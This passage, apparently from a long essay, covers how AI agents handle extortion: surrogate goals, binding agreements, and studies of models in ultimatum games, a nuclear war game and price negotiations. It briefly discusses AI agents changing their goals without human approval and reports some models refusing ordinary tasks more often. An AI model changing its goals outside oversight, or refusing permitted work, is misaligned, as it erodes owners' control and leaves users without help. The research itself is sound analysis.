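| How the agent responds | Threat against the owner | Threat against the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 10 | 10 |
| Refuses 60% of the time | 22 | 4 |
| Always refuses | 30 | 0 |

A surrogate goal is therefore useless to an agent that always pays and most valuable to one that always refuses. It also tempts Bob to make the agent refuse more often, since refusing no longer harms him. If the agent refuses surrogate threats more often than real ones, Alice will go back to advertisements. If it refuses both more often, Bob suffers more whenever somebody ignores the surrogate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda warns that other parties may refuse to take part if they expect the arrangement to make an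 agent bargain harder.

Even if the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly more willing to give in to surrogate threats, or slightly less willing to give in to real ones. But he may not know how Alice compares the two options. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, discusses threateners who know better than the target how much they would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out each threat. Suppose the agent refuses half the time, and Alice would lose 5 by carrying out the threat involving the advertisements but 8 by carrying out the surrogate one. On average, she would gain 1.5 from making the real threat and nothing from making the surrogate one, so she would choose the real one.

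Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, a threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per threat and compared how often it gave in to each type.

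They tried four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step was a separate conversation.
- A variation used a model with extra training for the rewriting step.
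- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.

The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that only money will burn. In the last of the three steps, the model receives only an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested for side effects, using another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat, to see whether the models had become more likely to save it. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by just over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. It also made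 Claude 3 Opus score much worse on some general tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often. The three-step procedure seems the best of these methods overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Current models would probably follow the simple prompt better, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them. The experiment also tested only the target's side. All the threats came from prepared scenarios, so the results don't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could also answer hostile advertisements with its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

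Two parties who are willing to sign a binding agreement can reduce the damage without changing what either agent cares about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken. Each player secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement converts the pair of answers into real actions and payments. The numbers before the arrows are the original payoffs, and those after them are the payoffs under the agreement:

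| | Other player dares | Other player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 → −2, −2 | 5, 1 → 5, 3 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 → 3, 5 | 3, 3 → 4, 4 |

Every payoff $v$ becomes $0.5v + 2.5$. This leaves the players' incentives unchanged, so they should make the same choices, but no outcome is worse for either of them, and a collision gives each −2 instead of −9. The extra value comes from a move that one player would never make for its own benefit but that raises their combined payoff, which they then share. The players don't have to agree on who would have swerved. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that such agreements were possible much more often when the players could pay each other.

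An agent may have to adopt surrogate goals before it makes other commitments. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, if the agent fixes its demands first and adopts the surrogate afterwards, other parties may suspect that it set them high because it expected to lose nothing from conflict. A sensible safety rule, such as forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval, could also stop it from adopting a surrogate in an emergency when it can't reach anyone. The agenda suggests an exception for that case, but a threatener might then try to cut the agent off from its owner.

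## How language models respond to unfair offers and threats

Unless somebody builds refusal into an AI agent, its response to a threat depends on tendencies its language model acquired in training. Researchers have looked for these tendencies by making models unfair offers, putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises, and having them haggle over prices. Few of these experiments involve extortion in the strict sense, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested.

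### Unfair offers

Tak and colleagues had language models play the responder in the ultimatum game. The sum to be split ranged from 5 to 15 dollars, and the models answered every whole-dollar offer below half, 47 splits in all, with one word, "accept" or "reject". The researchers wanted to know whether sadness or disgust would change the answers, because earlier experiments had found that people in those moods reject more unfair offers.

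The researchers induced emotions in two ways. They either wrote the emotion into the prompt, for example by giving the model a sad persona, or added a pattern associated with sadness to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. The second method changes the model's processing without mentioning the emotion in the prompt.

Most of the models rejected more offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust. The main exception was the version of Olmo3-7B that answers without reasoning first, whose answers changed less or in the opposite direction. The other models were versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, mostly small and all now dated. The ultimatum test did not include anger, the emotion that theories of commitment rely on most.

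Another test did include anger and fear, and had models choose between a sure sum and a gamble. Qwen3-4B almost never gambled when the prompt told it to be afraid, even if only mildly. When told to be angry, it gambled more, sometimes when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum. Changing the model's activations instead of the prompt had smaller effects, and its choices still depended on the size of the payoffs.

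Refusing a threat that may be a bluff is also a gamble, whereas paying is a certain loss. If the results carry over, a frightened agent would pay and an angry one would refuse, as the earlier argument about fear suggested. They may well not carry over, because these gambles were over small imaginary winnings. Threateners can't normally alter a model's activations, but they can write a frightening message. A stranger's message would presumably have less influence than the model's own instructions, which were the source of the emotion in the experiment.

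### Paying to punish

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would give up points to punish someone who had treated another player unfairly. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. The researchers compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated participants run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all four.

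The models punished much more than people did. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times a person's, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. People punished more as the split became less equal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models behaved more as if a split were simply fair or unfair. Their punishment rate jumped between an even split and 16–14, then stayed about as high up to 20–10. They also responded less to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was more expensive.

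A target that ignored its own losses would be very hard to extort, because a threatener couldn't get its way by threatening more harm, as it can with an angry human. But punishing someone in this experiment required only a small sacrifice. An observer who gave up 9 points to take 16 from the divider lost 0.56 points for each point of punishment, compared with 1.33 for a target that refuses to pay 10 under a threat of 30. The sharp line between fair and unfair would also cause trouble in business. A purchasing agent that reacted to a 16–14 split as strongly as to a 20–10 split might reject a supplier whose price was only slightly high.

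The observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. They punished more when they rated their feelings as unpleasant, and this link was stronger in three of the four models than in people. To test whether the rating itself affected punishment, Liu and colleagues asked only some participants to rate their feelings before deciding. Both people and models punished more when they had to give a rating. The increase was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. In a further test, people who solved sums on the rating grid punished less than people who used it to rate their feelings.

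So asking a model how it feels does affect its choice. It is less clear that anything like a feeling does, since a model that has just given a very negative rating may punish to stay consistent with it. Either way, the owner has a practical problem, because if an agent's willingness to retaliate depends on whether somebody has asked how it feels, other people can change that willingness.

### Repeating published results

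Language models are trained on thousands of papers, textbooks and blog posts explaining that people reject low offers in the ultimatum game, and some of these add that sad people reject more. Tak and colleagues suspect that this is why sadness had such a consistent effect across models. A model that repeats a known result in the game may respond quite differently when an extortionist writes to it about a customer database.

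Their other tests complicate this explanation. People usually want more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. This "endowment effect" is at least as famous as the ultimatum game, but every model tested showed the reverse, setting lower selling prices than buying prices. Qwen3-4B also showed little loss aversion, another textbook finding. So models don't automatically reproduce every finding about human behaviour in their training data. Perhaps they do so mainly when the prompt is easy to identify as a known experiment. A question about the price of a mug looks like any other question about prices, whereas a prompt with a proposer, a split and a choice between "accept" and "reject" is almost certainly the ultimatum game.

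The results from altering activations are harder to explain as role-play, because nothing in the prompt mentions an emotion. Of these experiments, they come closest to testing whether emotion-like internal states change how a model bargains. However, the effects were small and unreliable, and the researchers can't be sure which emotion they induced. Angry people recommend less welfare for the poor, but models with the "anger" pattern recommended more. The researchers suggest that the pattern may mix personal anger with moral outrage. A developer who tried to make an agent angrier this way might get one that was indignant on behalf of others but still paid when somebody threatened its owner.

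None of this tests whether a model would keep rejecting unfair offers under pressure. Researchers would need to test that in an unfamiliar situation with the same payoffs, losses that grew each round, and an opponent who argued back. They would also have to give the model a task that it could fail by refusing, because it loses nothing when it turns down 2 imaginary dollars.

If a developer did build an agent that rejected unfair offers, other people would probably tolerate it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, who earned a bonus for guessing how socially appropriate most others would rate various choices. Participants considered a rejection by a language model no less appropriate than the same rejection by a person. But when the recipient couldn't reject an offer, they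 rated a language model's offer as less appropriate than a person's. When the recipient could, they thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than one from a person.

### Threats in a nuclear war game

The most detailed test of how models respond to threats is a war game described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all have newer successors, led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

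The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%) and held steady or escalated after the rest. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight actions that conceded something, not even the mildest, a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

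These figures may make the models look better at ignoring threats than they are. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, and its opponents had good reason to ignore them because it often acted more mildly than it had threatened to. Claude Sonnet 4 had a better record of following through, yet opponents de-escalated after 29% of its threats, hardly more than after GPT-5.2's. It made only 34 threats, which is too few to show whether a reputation for following through helped. It would also be useful to know how often sides de-escalated without being threatened, since some of the 77 de-escalations might have happened anyway.

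The refusals didn't stop the threats either. Bluffing can be worthwhile even against a target that usually refuses, and players in Payne's game had almost nothing to lose by it, because a threat was just a sentence in a public statement.

The rules of the game also gave the models little reason to concede. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A side that conceded therefore lost more ground than one that returned to its starting positions, and it got nothing back unless the opponent relented. Nuclear war wore down both sides' forces, but the winner was still whoever held more territory, with no deduction for destroyed cities. A target of extortion has more reason to concede, because paying 10 saves it from losing 30.

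Another rule made bluffing less effective. A threat to destroy the other side's cities was worth much less territory until either side had used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. The rule was meant to distinguish talking about nuclear weapons from using them, but it also rewarded models for using them.

The instructions pushed in the same direction. In one scenario, allies had said they would reconsider their commitments if the model's country backed down. In another, a country that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The country profiles described one leader as anxious not to seem weak and the other as an unpredictable man who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. When Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a strategic asset, it was partly following that description.

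Payne suggests that the models made no concessions because training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or because they may have thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring seems a simpler explanation for most of the pattern, but not all of it. A symbolic gesture would have lost very little territory, and one might expect a losing side to try it at least once in 21 games.

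Some refusals were clearly mistakes. In two games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked and won. GPT-5.2 had chosen the level just below all-out war in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other, but random accidents built into the simulation escalated both to all-out war. Gemini refused because it predicted that the threats were empty. An agent that refuses for this reason isn't disposed to refuse threats in general, since it would give in if it predicted the opposite, and it suffers the full harm when its prediction is wrong.

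GPT-5.2 shows how misleading a model's past behaviour can be. In games without a deadline it was restrained, and it lost all four against other models. With a deadline it won six out of eight. In half of its games without a deadline, it never went beyond moving nuclear weapons forward, whereas in a typical deadline game it went at least as far as threatening cities. The change was large, but the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain all of it.

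Giving ground in relaxed negotiations but refusing violently under a deadline would be about the worst combination for an agent facing extortion. A threatener who had seen only the relaxed negotiations would expect the agent to give in, but would provoke a violent refusal by making a threat with a deadline. The agent would therefore attract as many threats as one that gives in, and lose as much from each threat as one that refuses. Owners would have to test an agent with and without deadlines before telling anyone how it responds to threats.

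### When giving way is sensible

Agents did make some concessions in a much smaller dispute, over a meeting time. In Smith and colleagues' study, agents instructed to coerce the other side did somewhat better than agents told to negotiate fairly, but failed talks cancelled most of the gain.

These talks are closer to the basic model of extortion than the war game is, because both sides lose if they fail to agree. Coercion gained so little overall that the targets' refusal rate was probably not far below the refusal threshold for this dispute. But some talks may have failed because the coercing agent was too stubborn, so the failures may not all reflect the targets' resolve.

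Conceding in such talks isn't necessarily a weakness, because an inconvenient meeting is often better than none. The two experiments suggest that whether models concede depends on what they gain by it. They made no concessions in a game that gave them almost nothing in return, but made some in a game where conceding secured a deal.

The surrogate-goal experiment can't fill the gap between these two cases, because the standard prompt that Oesterheld and colleagues used told the model never to give in to silly or non-credible threats and always to give in to highly effective ones. The model's rate of giving in therefore reflects how well it followed those instructions, and is little evidence of what it would have done without them.

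### Whether better models are harder to exploit

Most other experiments on bargaining between models contain no threats of harm, but they show whether a more capable model, or one that reasons for longer, is harder to take advantage of.

In the widest comparison, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties and decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable models increased the total value that the parties got from a deal, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Play shifts from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. Differences in ability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games. An owner who sends a weak agent to negotiate with a strong one can therefore expect to lose out, even if nobody makes a threat.

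An earlier study, *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), compared four models with human negotiators and found that the better models didn't negotiate better. The models made extreme demands whether their position was strong or weak, whereas people adjusted their demands. Four models are too few to reveal a trend, and models have improved since. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, itself now superseded, matched or outperformed trained business students in cases from an MBA negotiation course.

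*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a model's share of the gains can depend more on which company made it than on how capable it is, though weaker models made most of the agreements that the study classed as unsafe. Training for a specific kind of bargaining can also make up for a lack of general ability, as it did for the fairly small model described earlier that haggled successfully against GPT-5.4.

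According to the same study, an owner can choose how patient an agent acts, but delay still does the owner just as much harm. In Abreu and Gul's model, the more patient side gets a better deal. A hospital could therefore instruct its agent to negotiate with a ransomware gang as if the hospital were in no hurry. But the hospital would still be without its files while the agent waited, and a gang that knew this might not believe the agent's patience was real.

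### Simple stubbornness against reasoning

The TERMS-Bench benchmark directly compares models that reason with scripts that don't. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models haggle over a price with the same simulated opponent, in 1,800 negotiations each. They also tested three scripts that, with every offer, moved a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own price limit. The results below include four of the models, all of which now have successors. The surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept.

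| Negotiator | Share of the surplus it obtained | Deals reached when one was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 99% |
| Script conceding 30% each time | 39% | 100% |
| Script conceding 10% each time | 29% | 95% |
| Script conceding 1% each time | 27% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 52% |

The leading models all beat the three scripts, and the most stubborn script did worst of the three. It missed more deals, and when it did reach one, it got 30% of the surplus, compared with 39% for the most flexible script. GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest model tested, did worse than any of the scripts, mostly because it refused too often. It failed to close almost half of the possible deals, but when it did reach one, it got 36% of the surplus, almost as much as the best script.

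These results are a reason not to make an agent rigid in ordinary trade, but they don't refute the idea that limited reflection protects against extortion. Stubbornness would deter a threatener who recognised in advance that an agent was following a stubborn script and decided to leave it alone. The simulated opponent couldn't do this because it followed a formula that reacted to recent offers.

One finding supports restricting what opponents can say to a model. All 13 models got a smaller share, by between 1 and 6 percentage points, when the opponent's messages gave accurate hints about how tough it was than when the messages gave little away, even though the hints should have helped. The researchers think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure unsettled them. Most models did worst against an opponent that bargained hard and used pressuring language.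 A purchasing agent that accepts only a form with fields for price and quantity would avoid such messages. The benefit may be small in practice, since the drop in the models' share was smaller when the researchers used prices and descriptions of real products from Amazon.

In negotiations where the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so no deal could suit both sides, 12 of the 13 leading models never agreed to one. This shows they could stick to a fixed limit they had been given. Extortion is harder to handle because the threatener moves the limit by making refusal worse for the target.

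### More time to think

The evidence that longer reasoning improves bargaining is weaker than the evidence that greater ability does. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that giving models more computing time to reason before they acted did not reliably improve their bargaining. TERMS-Bench can't show whether longer reasoning helps, because it ran every model at its highest available reasoning setting, but its results suggest one reason it may not. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 exactly what it should believe about its opponent, given the evidence so far, closed only about 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-perfect strategy, so its difficulty was in deciding what to do while it was still uncertain.

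As mentioned earlier, reasoning makes models better at maximising expected gains. In the punishment experiment, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were also more sensitive to cost than the other two. A model that changes in this way should become harder to bluff but more likely to pay someone committed to carrying out a threat. Reasoning about policies could prevent that, but a model that reasons for longer won't necessarily do it.

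Reasoning also doesn't make a model immune to emotional pressure. Tak and colleagues found that models followed induced emotions more closely when they reasoned first. A model prompted to be afraid would calculate which option had the higher expected value, then choose the safe one instead because it was supposed to be afraid.

None of these experiments varied how long the same model could reason about a threat from a committed extortionist, so it remains unclear whether longer reasoning would make a model pay more often.
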